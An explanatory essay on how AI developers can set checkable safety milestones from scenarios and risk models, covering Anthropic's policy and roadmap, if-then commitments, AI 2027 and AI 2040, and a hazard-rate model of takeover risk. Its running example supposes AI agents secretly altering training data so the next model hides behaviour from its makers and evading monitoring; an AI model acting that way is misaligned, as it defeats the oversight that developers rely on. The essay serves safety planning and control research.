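# Setting measurable safety milestones for AI developers from scenarios and risk models

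## What a measurable safety milestone is

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models have published plans for keeping those models from causing a catastrophe. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) described catastrophes as being on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For example, a model might help someone make a biological weapon or sabotage the work people give it. Aviation regulators can base safety levels on long experience of how aircraft fail. AI developers have no such record and can't reasonably wait for one, so they have to check their preparations against something they can observe before a catastrophe happens.

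A safety milestone is an intermediate result that an assessor can check, with a measure, a required level, and a date or a trigger. Developers, forecasters and economists have begun to derive milestones from written scenarios, models of how risk accumulates, and trends in what AI can do. They work backwards from these to what a developer would have to show, and by when. How far a milestone can be relied on depends on which kind of source it came from, and the terms for these sources are easy to confuse.

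### Five terms and one example

A hypothetical company uses AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) for a growing share of its research, including training the next model. All the numbers in this example are invented.

A scenario describes a course of events that could happen, not necessarily the most likely one. In one scenario, AI agents take over most of the training work in spring 2027, one of them alters the training data so that the next model will hide certain behaviour from its makers, and no human notices for three months. This may be worth planning for even if the scenario's author thinks it unlikely.

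A projection is what a model or trend yields if its stated assumptions hold, and making one doesn't require believing that it will come true. Suppose the agents now have a time horizon of 20 hours at a 50 percent success rate, meaning they can finish half of the tasks that take a skilled person 20 hours, and that this horizon doubles every four months. It would double three times in a year, so the projected horizon a year from now is 20 × 2³ = 160 hours, about a month of full-time work.

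A forecast, unlike a projection, is a probability or date that someone believes, all things considered. The company's head of research has seen the projection, but she also expects a chip shortage and suspects that month-long tasks are harder than their length suggests. She therefore gives only a 30 percent chance that the agents will be doing most of the training work within the year.

A target is the outcome the company means to secure, such as a chance of at most 1 percent that tampering gets into a released model unnoticed during the year. (Another kind of target, the risk ceiling, caps the hazard rate, which is the chance per month that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet.) Nobody can observe a 1 percent chance, but the company can observe whether it has met a milestone. For example, a milestone might require that by 1 January 2027 an outside team plants 100 alterations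 in the training data and the monitoring system flags at least 95 of them within a day.

Published plans don't always distinguish scenarios from forecasts. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of dated safety goals, Anthropic (2026) calls it "plausible, as soon as early 2027" that its systems could fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams. It is safer to treat this as a scenario than as a forecast, because the roadmap gives no probability for it and no model from which the date follows.

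### The parts of a milestone

To tell whether a company met its milestone, an outsider needs to know six things: the quantity measured, the test that measures it, the required level, the date or trigger, who judges the result, and what happens if the company misses. In the example, the quantity is the share of alterations caught, and the test is planting 100 of them. The quantity is nearly always an indicator, meaning a measurable stand-in for a risk or for the strength of a safeguard, and it can diverge from what it stands for. For instance, planted alterations may well be cruder than the ones a capable agent would make. It also matters a good deal whether the person judging the result works for the company. A milestone with no consequence for a miss can still be checked, but it creates little incentive to meet it on time.

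Two of Anthropic's goals show the difference these parts make. The company runs a bug-bounty programme that pays outsiders for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model past its restrictions. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) records that in February 2026 the company undertook to build an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the programme's participants together. The other goal, still on the roadmap in October 2026, is to establish "comprehensive, centralized records" of all critical AI development and to have AI search them for signs of theft or sabotage. If the company misses either goal, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires it to discuss the miss in the Risk Reports it publishes every three to six months.

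| Part | Jailbreak-finding goal | Records goal |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Jailbreaks found in the filters against chemical and biological weapons requests | Share of critical development activity on record |
| Test | A report comparing internal findings with the bounty findings | None in the public text |
| Required level | At least equal to all bounty participants together | "Comprehensive" |
| Date | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
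| Assessor | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| If missed | Discussion in a Risk Report | Discussion in a Risk Report |

The jailbreak goal is a fairly good milestone. Its level is set relative to a human benchmark, so the company doesn't have to invent a number. Its test is weaker. Anthropic had to establish in its report whether the internal findings were "more substantial in aggregate", but the goal's text gives no way to weigh one severe jailbreak against fifty minor ones. When Anthropic declared the goal complete in October 2026, it relied on a head-to-head count over 24 pairings of bounty question and filter, a comparison the goal had not specified. Anthropic also attached "moderate confidence" to the goal, which is a forecast about the milestone rather than part of it.

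The records goal has a date but doesn't define which activities are critical or what share of them must be recorded for the records to count as comprehensive. Two honest assessors could look at the same logs on 1 January 2027 and disagree about whether the goal was met. This could be fixed fairly easily by listing the critical systems, requiring records of 99 percent of the actions taken on them, and having an auditor draw 500 such actions from other sources and look for each in the central log. Anthropic redacts the public roadmap and gives the full version to all full-time employees and its board, so insiders may be working to a more precise definition, but outsiders can't grade the company against it.

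### Dates and triggers

Both goals are date-bound, meaning they fall due on a calendar date whatever AI systems can do by then. A trigger-based commitment falls due when a model reaches a stated capability. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the general form: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays release or further development if they are not. In its worked example, the trigger is a model whose advice would give a malicious person a substantial chance, "for instance, greater than 10 percent", of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The person has a college education, no deep expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend. These figures are illustrations, not estimates. Once a model reaches the trigger, the developer may offer it only where a determined user would reliably fail to get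 that advice, and must store it where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it.

The commitment is attractive because people can agree to it even if they disagree about when the capability will arrive. Those who expect it next year also expect the safeguards next year, while those who think it is decades away expect to pay for little more than the tests.

A milestone set by date relies on a forecast of when the danger will arrive, and it can fall due too late. The largest security goal on Anthropic's roadmap, a broad hardening of its internal systems against theft and tampering, is due on 1 July 2027. Anthropic considers automated research, the development that would make this hardening most urgent, plausible from early 2027. It expects to have accomplished most of its goals by early 2027, but the examples it lists do not include this one. If automated research arrived that early and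 Anthropic finished the hardening on its due date, the company could be exposed for several months without missing a deadline.

A trigger can also fail because a model crosses it before the safeguard exists. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, describes such a case in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). The old policy implied that Anthropic would have to protect its models against state-backed thieves once they passed certain capability thresholds. The company's leadership saw a reasonable probability of crossing those thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such protection in that time without pausing development or doing something equivalent. He thought it would be a mistake for Anthropic to pause alone. He writes that this created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the models lacked those capabilities, though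 he does not think the company made unreasonable calls.

Not everyone would see this as an argument against triggers. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, starts from a commitment that someone might have written in 2020 to stop if AI shows deceptive or misaligned behaviour. It argues that models have since shown such behaviour or come close, that nobody knows which safeguards would be appropriate, and that companies should therefore pause. On that view, the commitment is meant for exactly the situation in which the safeguard is missing. The post disagrees with Karnofsky about whether one company's pause would lower the overall risk, and rewording the trigger won't settle that disagreement.

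It can also be unclear whether a model has crossed a trigger. Anthropic switched on stronger protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that its models posed a low risk of helping novices with weapons. More than nine months later, according to Karnofsky, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Developers can leave a buffer by acting when tests suggest that a model is near the capability, but they must decide how wide to make it. Anthropic's first policy had a sixfold buffer, but the company dropped the figure in 2024 because the science of testing could not support a precise one.

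A developer can use the two forms together. It can forecast when its models will reach a trigger and count back from then to set dates for the safeguards, as the Carnegie Endowment recommends. The dates are only as reliable as the forecast, but the trigger still applies if the models reach it earlier than forecast.

### Evaluations, safety cases and safety frameworks

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. For the weapons trigger, the ideal experiment would give one group of determined novices a laboratory and the model, give a control group the laboratory and ordinary sources, and compare how often each group succeeds. The difference is the model's uplift, or how much it raises a person's success at a task compared with other tools. Nobody can run this experiment with a real weapon, but researchers can substitute a harmless pathogen that poses similar difficulties or, far more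 cheaply, ask the model questions about biology. Answering questions is easier than advising on the whole project, so a model that does badly is probably a long way from the trigger, while one that does well may or may not be close to it.

A safeguard evaluation tests the protections around the model. The usual method is red-teaming, in which a team tries to extract dangerous help and approves the protections only if it cannot. A thief who copied the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) could remove its refusals. Protection against such theft is harder to test by red-teaming because it depends on many practices, and one weak practice can undo the rest.

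A safety case interprets test results. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines one as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for the setting in which it will be used. It has an objective, arguments that the system meets the objective, evidence for the arguments, and a scope within which they hold. The reader assumes that the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise. In a sketch meant only to show the form, the objective is a chance below one in ten million per year that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths. The sketch allows for a year of expected improvement in the model, after which the case expires and the developer must write a new one.

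A safety case covers one system, while a safety framework is the developer's standing plan for assessing and reducing the risks of all its most advanced systems. The framework usually contains the developer's trigger-based commitments. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, compares the kinds of threshold such plans can use. Computing power used for training is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, and an explicit limit on risk is closest to what people care about but very hard to estimate. Most developers have compromised by basing their thresholds on capabilities.

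### From thresholds to dated goals

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, and its revisions show how the commitments have changed in form. In September 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. One trigger was 50 percent success across a list of tasks that test for early signs that a model can replicate itself without human help. In October 2024 the company reduced this to a checkpoint that prompts further testing, because it had decided that this level of ability did not call for the stronger safeguards. On 24 February 2026 it rewrote the whole policy. It dropped the general pledge to pause, leaving a narrower one for a situation in which Anthropic has a clear lead, made the capability thresholds mainly a basis for recommendations to the whole industry, and added the roadmap of dated goals. In the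 current text Anthropic describes these as "not hard commitments but rather public goals". The company argued that a developer pausing alone would leave the lead to less careful competitors. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, accept much of that reasoning but object that the company now sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

The rewrite also changed how goals are set. According to Karnofsky, the old goals came from asking what would make the risk low, and several proved impossible to reach in time. The new ones are supposed to be "ambitious but achievable", because people work harder towards a goal they think they can reach. That seems right about motivation, but a company can meet every achievable goal on its list and still be far from an acceptable level of risk. To find out whether it is, someone has to start from an acceptable level of risk and work out what reaching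 it would require.

### The chain from scenario to response

The invented company can do this in a few lines. Its scenario is an agent that tampers with the training of the next model, and its target is a chance of at most 1 percent that this happens unnoticed within the year. Between the target and anything measurable lies an intermediate quantity, the share of tampering that the monitoring misses. If there is at most one attempt in the year,

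chance of unnoticed tampering = chance of an attempt × chance that monitoring misses it.

Suppose the company's experts put the chance of an attempt at 20 percent. The monitoring may then miss at most 0.01 / 0.20 = 5 percent, so the milestone is 95 in 100. The last link is the response. If the monitoring flags fewer than 95, the agents lose the ability to change training data until the monitoring passes a retest. This response is an intervention, which is any measure meant to lower risk, such as a safeguard on one model, a legal requirement or a slower pace of development.

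The 20 percent is the experts' judgment, since nobody has watched a few hundred such companies for a year and counted the attempts. If the experts had said 50 percent, the permitted miss rate would have been 2 percent and the milestone 98 in 100. A company that caught 96 in 100 would then have failed instead of passed, with no change in its monitoring.

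## Working back from written scenarios

The company in that example worked back from a one-sentence scenario. Planners call this method backcasting. They fix an end state, ask what must be true just before it, and repeat the question until they reach something people can start and check now.

Suppose the company wants its agents to do most of the training work in spring 2028, without any tampering going unnoticed. Just before then, it needs a monitoring system that the agents can't get around. To test that system, it needs a team that has agents try to evade the monitoring and counts how many succeed. To count reliably, the team needs records of what the agents do on the company's critical systems, and it can't confirm that the records are complete without a list of those systems. One employee could write that list this month, and an auditor could compare it with the machines the company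 runs.

Each step back is a claim that the later thing can't happen without the earlier one, and such claims are often too strong. For example, the company could also remove the agents' permission to change training data, and then a weaker monitoring system might be enough. It is worth asking at each step whether there is another way to reach the later one.

A planner can also run a scenario forward from today by asking what happens next. This works better for finding branch points, where someone's decision changes the course of events, and the early signs that one is near. When the company does this with its scenario, it finds that the agents soon produce more changes than the staff can read, and a manager has to decide whether changes may go through without a person's approval. The early sign is the share of changes that nobody reads, which the company can measure weekly.

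Some groups build forward scenarios systematically. For *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, staff at the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, started from 25 factors and kept nine, such as whether AI agents can speed up AI research at least threefold. They treated each as a yes-or-no question, which gave 512 (2⁹) combinations. They discarded those that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and ended up with five scenarios, each with two endings. The staff explain that they left out futures in which powerful models are free to download and no large-scale misuse follows because they thought these less useful to policymakers, not because they thought them unlikely. The share of bleak scenarios in the set therefore shouldn't be read as the probability of a bleak future.

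Working backwards can also test someone else's forecast. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* describes what the years up to 2027 would have to look like for Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI to come true. The author thinks that course of events is very unlikely, at around 6 percent, and wishes Anthropic had also made intermediate predictions that people could check.

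### Goals by stage of capability

*The Checklist* (2024) is an early attempt to list everything a developer would have to get done. Sam Bowman, who led a technical safety research group at Anthropic, wrote it to give his own view, not the company's. He sorts the goals into three stages by what the company's best models can do. In the first stage, models can't yet replace people. In the second, they can take over any job a person could do remotely, including AI research. In the third, they are far beyond people in most fields. Bowman lists 19 goals for the first stage and six for the second. He lists none for the third because he hopes the company will have no major decisions left to make by then.

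The other two lists follow from the empty one. Models far more capable than people could quickly undermine the company's safety measures if they had the wrong aims. Bowman therefore wants the company to have solved the core of alignment (getting a model to pursue the aims its developers intend), or some nearly equivalent problem, by the end of the second stage. He expects human-level AI systems to do much of that research. The company must therefore be able to get useful work out of those systems before it can fully trust them, and much of the first list is meant to make that possible.

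Few of the 25 goals come with a measure. The best candidate for one is the goal of making early models harmless even if they are trying to do harm. Bowman proposes building small, deliberately misaligned systems and letting them try to beat the safeguards, partly because progress on this looks easier to measure than progress on alignment. A developer could report the share of attempts that succeeded. He also says the tests for each level of danger should be ready by the time models reach the level below, and an outsider could check whether they were. He proposes no measure for the goal of "largely solving" alignment for early models.

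Parts of the list are out of date, because its danger levels and its goal of being ready to pause belong to the policy Anthropic has since rewritten. Bowman took the goals more seriously than the division into stages, since a model's risk might not rise in step with its capability.

A developer that plans for only one good outcome has no alternative if alignment proves too hard. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) starts from a scenario in which the US government takes direct control of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most human work. It proposes that the project keep assessing whether it is on track to control systems more intelligent than people, and stay able to turn away from rapid development if it isn't. One of the proposed safety features is compulsory reporting at regular intervals, so that the project finds out in time if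 it needs to slow down. Anyone with access can check whether a report arrived, but to judge whether the project is on track, someone must first specify which results would mean it isn't.

### AI 2027 and AI 2040

*AI 2027*, published in 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, moves forward in time. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, that concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research. The authors drew on trends, wargames and expert comments, and they call the scenario their best guess in their summary, so it is also partly a forecast.

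AI 2027 is meant as a description, so the reader has to derive the safety goals. At one point in the scenario, OpenBrain is using a system that makes its research 50 times faster and can't tell whether the system is aligned, while a Chinese competitor is two months behind. To avoid this situation, OpenBrain would have needed a test of the system's alignment, and either a longer lead or an agreement with the competitor. Outsiders can roughly estimate a lead in months, but nobody knows how to build the alignment test.

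In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025 and found that the quantities it had put numbers on moved at roughly 65 percent of the predicted pace. If that ratio held, something the scenario puts 12 months away would take about 18 months (12 / 0.65). Revenue, which is easy to count, ran ahead of the scenario, as one of the graders wrote in a reply on the blog Second Thoughts. But the scenario depends much more on how far AI speeds up AI research, which proved very hard to grade. The AI Futures Project now thinks it set its early-2025 figure for this speed-up too high, and it remains very unsure of the true level. A developer that wanted to use such a speed-up as a trigger would first have to find a way to measure it.

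In July 2026 the same group published a plan in the form of a scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*. The announcement, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, describes it as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In it, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, or AI far beyond the ablest people, from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains the steps in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Taken from the end, they run roughly like this:

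1. Around 2040, governments let aligned AI systems take over certain safeguards, such as control of nuclear weapons, and superintelligence follows.
2. To get systems they can trust that far, they spend years having AI at the level of top human geniuses work on alignment inside guarded data centres.
3. To hold AI at that level, both countries must keep to a shared ceiling on capability.
4. Neither will keep to it without seeing what the other's chips are doing, so both must locate their chips and open their data centres to inspectors.
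5. Inspectors need monitoring technology that doesn't exist yet and would take one or two years to get ready.

The last two steps produce goals that people can work on now. Kokotajlo named some in a July 2026 interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), including verification devices and kits that would let existing data centres run models but not train new ones. Step 4 includes an estimate that the two governments could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips, but nobody has carried out such a search. A government could test the estimate on a small scale by withholding the locations of 1,000 of its own chips from a search team and counting how many the team finds, though a rival would presumably hide its chips better.

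Other details become measurable with some arithmetic. The guarded data centres are supposed to have such slow outside connections that copying a model's weights out would take decades. If the weights fill 10 terabytes (an invented size) and copying them must take at least 20 years, the connection can carry at most about 127 kilobits per second (8 × 10¹³ bits divided by 6.3 × 10⁸ seconds), which an inspector could measure. That limit allows only about 2,600 words of plain English a second, which might be enough for a research site but not for a site serving millions of customers.

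Step 1 has no such test. Governments are supposed to hand over control once they are very certain that the AI systems are fully aligned, but nobody can yet say what evidence would justify that certainty.

### Scenario scrutiny

The AI Futures Project also uses detailed scenarios to test other people's proposals. Its *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* asks anyone proposing a policy to write a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better. At every turn, the writer asks what happens next and whether each company or government has already done whatever best serves its interests. If someone acts against their interests, the writer has to explain why.

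One example is a law that makes AI companies liable for the harm they cause. In the scenario, OpenBrain has doubts about its system and a rival close behind. The law may have prevented some risky releases earlier, but it has little influence on a company deciding whether to keep using a system internally when the alternative is losing the race. Someone who worries mostly about criminals misusing AI would choose a different scenario, in which the courts have time to act and the law works better. The authors accept this, and agree that liability could be a useful part of a larger package. They only ask its supporters to say which future they have in mind.

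The invented company's response, which is to take away the agents' access to training data when the monitoring fails, can be checked the same way. Suppose that fixing the monitoring takes three months and the nearest competitor is two months behind. Cutting off access would then lose the company its lead, so the managers responsible for doing it would have a strong reason to dispute the monitoring test instead. The milestone therefore needs a judge who doesn't answer to those managers, which would be easy to miss from reading the rule alone.

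Passing the test isn't enough to show that a policy is good. The authors compare the test to asking a construction firm for a blueprint, which lets the client reject unrealistic bids but doesn't require the client to accept the rest.

### Attaching probabilities

In 2023 Metaculus, a forecasting platform, and the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, held a two-day workshop with about 20 forecasters and specialists. The organisers wrote four scenarios for 2030, ranging from a lasting pause in AI development to human extinction. Participants gave probabilities for events and policies along the way rather than for the scenarios themselves, which makes the results more useful for choosing goals.

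For instance, they considered a rule to stop language models from calling on themselves through the interface that programmers use. The median participant put the chance of such a rule by 2027 at 7 percent. The chance that AI agents would start improving their own supporting software was 90 percent without the rule and 67 percent with it. Taken together, these give

0.07 × 67% + 0.93 × 90% ≈ 88%.

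If campaigners could raise the chance of the rule passing from 7 to 50 percent, the result would fall to about 79 percent. This assumes that the rule causes the whole difference between 90 and 67 percent. Some of the difference may arise because a world that passes such a rule is probably more careful in other ways. The estimates also come from very few people, since five or six participants answered the average question.

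The RAND researchers Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend conditional forecasts like these in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. They point out that knowing an event has a 20 percent chance of happening does little to help a decision-maker judge whether a given action would change that chance. Language models drafted most of the report, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it.

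### Four goals in three scenarios

A developer that doesn't know which scenario will happen can compare its goals across several. The invented company here considers three. Under fast progress, its agents do most of its research within 15 months. Under steady progress, they reach that point in five years. Under a plateau, people are still doing most of the research ten years from now. The entries are illustrative judgments.

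| Goal | Fast progress | Steady progress | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Monitoring flags 95 of 100 planted alterations within a day | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| 2. A team posing as state-backed thieves fails to copy the weights in 90 days | Needed | Needed | Not needed |
| 3. Foreign inspectors can confirm within 24 hours that training has stopped | Needed | Can wait | Not needed |
| 4. The company publishes the weights of its best model within six months of release | Conflicts with goal 2 | Conflicts with goal 2 | Needed |

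The company can start on goal 1 without deciding which scenario it believes. Goal 3 matters only under fast progress, but if the monitoring technology takes one or two years, as Plan A estimates, a company with 15 months can't safely wait for signs that progress is fast. It has to pay for the work now, knowing that it may not need it, or accept that it will probably not have the technology if progress is fast.

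Goal 4 is there because, in a plateau, dependence on a few companies could be a bigger problem than the models themselves, and outsiders with the weights could find faults and build their own services. Under fast progress, publishing the weights could be disastrous. *A short summary of AI 2040* reports that Plan A advises against publishing the weights of the most advanced models, because secret projects could build on them and anyone could remove their refusals. Since publication can't be undone, it would be reasonable to wait until, say, the agents' time horizon has gone 18 months without doubling.

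Sarma and colleagues suggest that plans for harder scenarios often produce tools that are also useful in easier ones. This is true of goal 1 but not of goal 4, which a planner who considered only the fast scenario would not have written down. The summary of *AI 2040* similarly criticizes it for saying too little about what happens if AI improves more slowly than expected.

### Is a detailed scenario too improbable to plan from?

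A scenario becomes less probable with every step added to it, however plausible each step is. If a scenario has ten steps and each has an 80 percent chance given the ones before, the whole scenario has about an 11 percent chance (0.8¹⁰). Readers often feel that added steps make a scenario more probable, because people tend to think an event more likely when they can easily imagine it. The AI Futures Project raises this problem itself and warns against relying too heavily on any one scenario.

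How much this matters depends on what the scenario is for. A scenario written as a warning can be useful even if the whole story doesn't come true. The company needs its monitoring if an agent tampers with the training data by any route, so the chance that the goal matters can be far higher than the chance of the story that suggested it. A plan, however, succeeds only if every necessary step works. Plan A depends on the US and China opening their AI development to each other's inspectors, and participants in the 2023 workshop gave only a 16 percent chance that the two countries would sign a treaty on mutual transparency over large training runs by 2030. That estimate is old and comes from few people, but it covers just one step, and the plan also depends on the others.

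Kokotajlo's earlier record suggests that a scenario can be useful even when some of its details are wrong. In 2021 he wrote a scenario for the years to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praises its accuracy but lists some misses. He predicted that the US would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, but it did so in late 2022. Someone who used his scenario to prepare for export controls would have prepared for the right event, but would have been ready well over a year late if they had trusted his date.

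The main reply to the objection is that detail exposes steps that a vaguer plan would leave out. While being written, Plan A called for the US and China to agree to a pause before AI overtook the best programmers, but much of the technology for verifying such a pause didn't exist. Its authors noticed this and added a crash programme to develop the technology, and they say this changed their current priorities. Readers have found other gaps. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* points out that the world keeps adding computing power during the slowdown, while companies must publish new algorithms even if the authorities then ban their use. A government or company that broke the agreement could combine the two and might have superintelligence within a week. That flaw would be hard to find in a plan that only called for "a cautious slowdown".

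This is a good defence of scenarios as a way to find goals. It doesn't make the story more probable, and writers can still miss the parts they glossed over, perhaps while growing more confident because the rest is concrete. A story also can't show how strict a goal should be. Whether finding 98.5 percent of the chips is good enough depends on what someone could do with the other 1.5 percent. Plan A calculates that separately and estimates that a secret project with those chips would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage.

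## Working back from a limit on catastrophe risk

To decide how strict a goal should be, a planner can start from a target, such as the largest chance of catastrophe people will accept over some period, and calculate what a developer must achieve to meet it. The AI Futures Project sketched a calculation of this kind in August 2026, and the economist Li Gan has since built a full model on its numbers. Nearly all of those numbers are judgments, but the calculation shows how a requirement follows from a target and which unknown the requirement depends on most.

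### From a probability to a monthly cap

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that the US government could limit the existential risk each leading AI company creates per month. Existential risk here means roughly the chance that people permanently lose control to AI, and possibly die out. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's risk for an upcoming period, and the regulator would use a weighted average of their estimates.

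The worked example covers the takeoff period from the Automated Coder, an AI that fully automates software engineering, to top-expert-dominating AI, which beats the best human experts at virtually all mental work. In the example, takeoff at full speed lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Under a safety-case regime, in which the assessors judge the risk and the government caps it, the chance falls to around 40 percent and the US stays ahead of China. The AI Futures Project concludes that, with three leading companies, each may run a risk of roughly 1 percent a month on average. It chose these figures for illustration and says it is highly uncertain about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment.

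The last figure can be checked, though not by dividing 40 percent by the number of companies and months. Monthly chances of a catastrophe don't add up to the overall chance, because the catastrophe can happen only once. Hazard rates do add up. If the hazard is 0.01 a month for a year, the cumulative hazard H is 0.12. The chance of getting through the year is e^(−0.12), or about 89 percent, so the chance of catastrophe is about 11 percent. In general,

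P = 1 − e^(−H), and therefore H = −ln(1 − P).

A 75 percent chance of a takeover corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386, and a 40 percent chance to 0.511. Splitting 0.511 equally among three companies limits each to 0.170, or 0.95 percent a month over 18 months, which matches "roughly 1 percent". But a safety regime would presumably slow the companies down. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the US stopped, so the period could stretch to 30 months, which would lower each company's limit to 0.57 percent a month. If the government kept the limit at 1 percent and all three companies reached it every month for 30 months, the chance of a takeover would be 59 percent.

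The post doesn't show how it calculated the 1 percent figure, so it is unclear what length of time the figure assumes. The footnote attached to the figure discusses when a takeover becomes irreversible (perhaps when a chief executive can no longer switch off the company's data centre, perhaps much later). The post adds that the early months would probably be safer than the later ones, so the cap would have to be higher than the average.

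The 40 percent is a guess at the level of risk the US could reach alone without losing its lead, not a level that anyone finds acceptable. The AI Futures Project calls the resulting threshold of one percent a month enormously high in one sense. For comparison, it cites the US aviation regulator, which allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. One percent a month is about 14 in a million per hour, about 14,000 times the aviation limit.

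The cap would also be hard to enforce. The outside risk assessments that companies already accept don't include the numerical estimates the cap requires, and companies would press assessors to find their systems safe. A developer also can't plan its work from a cap alone, since "at most 1 percent a month" doesn't specify what to build or by when.

### Hazard, compute and safety knowledge

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, supplies that missing step. He imagines a government that promises both a risk ceiling, which caps the hazard rate, and a deadline. Under the deadline, each level of AI capability must arrive no more than 12 months later than it would at full speed, because a rival could overtake at any level. He then works out what a developer must do for both promises to hold.

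In his model, a single AI lab divides its compute (its chips and the data centres that run them) among three uses. At full speed, half goes to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. Total compute doubles every six months. Capability runs from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1 at top-expert-dominating AI. Quadrupling the compute in capability research doubles its speed, and the lab's improving models raise the speed further, until the same compute does research ten times as fast. As a result, the lab covers the upper half of the capability range in the last three of the 18 months. About three quarters of the danger also falls in those three months.

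Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, S, which includes methods for aligning models, looking inside them and testing them. Gan measures this stock by what it does to the hazard rate:

hazard = (h + k × pace) × e^(−S).

In this formula, h is the hazard per month from operating a model of a given capability. This hazard accumulates over time because a model in use gets new chances every month to act against its developers' intentions. The hazard from each unit of advance to a stronger model, whose properties nobody knows yet, is k. The total hazard from advances depends on how far the lab advances, not how fast. A pause therefore stops the hazard from advances but not the hazard from operation. Safety knowledge, S, scales down both. Each 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) added to S halves the hazard of every later model.

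Safety productivity is the speed at which S grows. With the usual 5 percent of compute in safety research, Gan's lab removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard each month. He assumes that half of this learning needs no dedicated compute, because the lab also learns by studying the models it has released. He assumes the other half grows with the square root of the share of compute in safety research. Moving all the compute into safety research multiplies that share by 20 but speeds up learning only 2.74 times (0.5 + 0.5 × √20).

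Gan worked out the 8.3 percent from the AI Futures Project's drop from 75 to 40 percent, not from an experiment. He treated the safety-case regime as a 12-month pause at the start, during which safety research continues at its usual share and compute doesn't grow. Twelve months at 8.3 percent leave 0.356 of the later hazard, reducing it from 1.386 to 0.493. The risk during the pause adds 0.018, and the total of 0.511 corresponds to the 40 percent outcome. The AI Futures Project never described its regime as this kind of pause, and Gan says that treating it as one is a modelling assumption.

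### How much safety knowledge a ceiling requires

The hardest model to keep under the ceiling is the last one. Without any safety knowledge, operating it would carry a hazard of h = 2.82 a month, which means that a takeover would come after about 11 days on average. Gan's ceiling for the three companies together is c = 0.0492 a month, about 1.6 percent for each. To get under it, the lab needs h × e^(−S) to be no more than c. Taking logarithms gives the minimum stock of safety knowledge:

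S ≥ ln(h / c) = ln 57 ≈ 4.05.

That is about 5.8 halvings. A lab that carried on at full speed with its usual 5 percent would manage 2.2 of them in 18 months.

If the lab puts all its compute into safety research, it adds 0.236 to S each month, so it needs at least 2.9 months for one halving and 4.05 / 0.236 = 17.2 months for the whole requirement. The deadline allows 30 months, made up of 18 months of full-speed development and 12 months of delay. But if the productivity of safety research is only half of Gan's fitted value, the lab needs 34 months to gain the same knowledge, and no lab can meet both promises. The break-even point is 17.2 / 30, or about 0.57 of the fitted value. Changing the order of the research or adding pauses doesn't help, because the calculation already assumes that all the lab's compute goes to safety research.

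This makes 0.57 necessary but not sufficient. A lab that puts all its compute into safety for 30 months never builds the final model. The calculation also leaves out the hazard from advancing to stronger models, which a lab has to accept to finish on time.

Gan set his ceiling so that a lab that slows down only as much as it must would use exactly the 12 months of delay. He didn't derive it from an acceptable level of risk either. A lab that ran at this ceiling for all 30 months would face a 77 percent chance of catastrophe, slightly more than at full speed. In his simulation, the lab that slows down only as much as it must is below the ceiling in the early months and still faces a 64.5 percent chance.

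A government that starts from a target has to work back from it to the ceiling. The table below applies Gan's formula to four ceilings. Only the first ceiling is Gan's, but all four calculations use his fitted productivity and his figure of 30 months.

| Total risk if companies run at the ceiling throughout | Ceiling per company per month | Cut needed in the final model's hazard | Shortest learning time | Lowest productivity that could work |
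|---|---|---|---|---|
| 77% | 1.64% | 57-fold | 17.2 months | 0.57 |
| 59% | 1% | 94-fold | 19.3 months | 0.64 |
| 40% | 0.57% | 166-fold | 21.7 months | 0.72 |
| 10% | 0.12% | 800-fold | 28.4 months | 0.95 |

Because learning reduces the hazard by repeated halving, tightening the target for total risk from 40 to 10 percent lowers the ceiling almost fivefold but adds less than seven months of learning. However, there is little time left to add. A ceiling low enough to guarantee a total risk of 1 percent would be impossible to meet from the first day, because in this scenario operating the first model already carries about seven times the permitted hazard.

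A ceiling limits total hazard only crudely, because a careful lab would spend most of the period far below it. Gan points out that a budget for cumulative hazard would limit the probability of catastrophe directly, though it would be subject to the same shortage of time.

### Learning first, then developing

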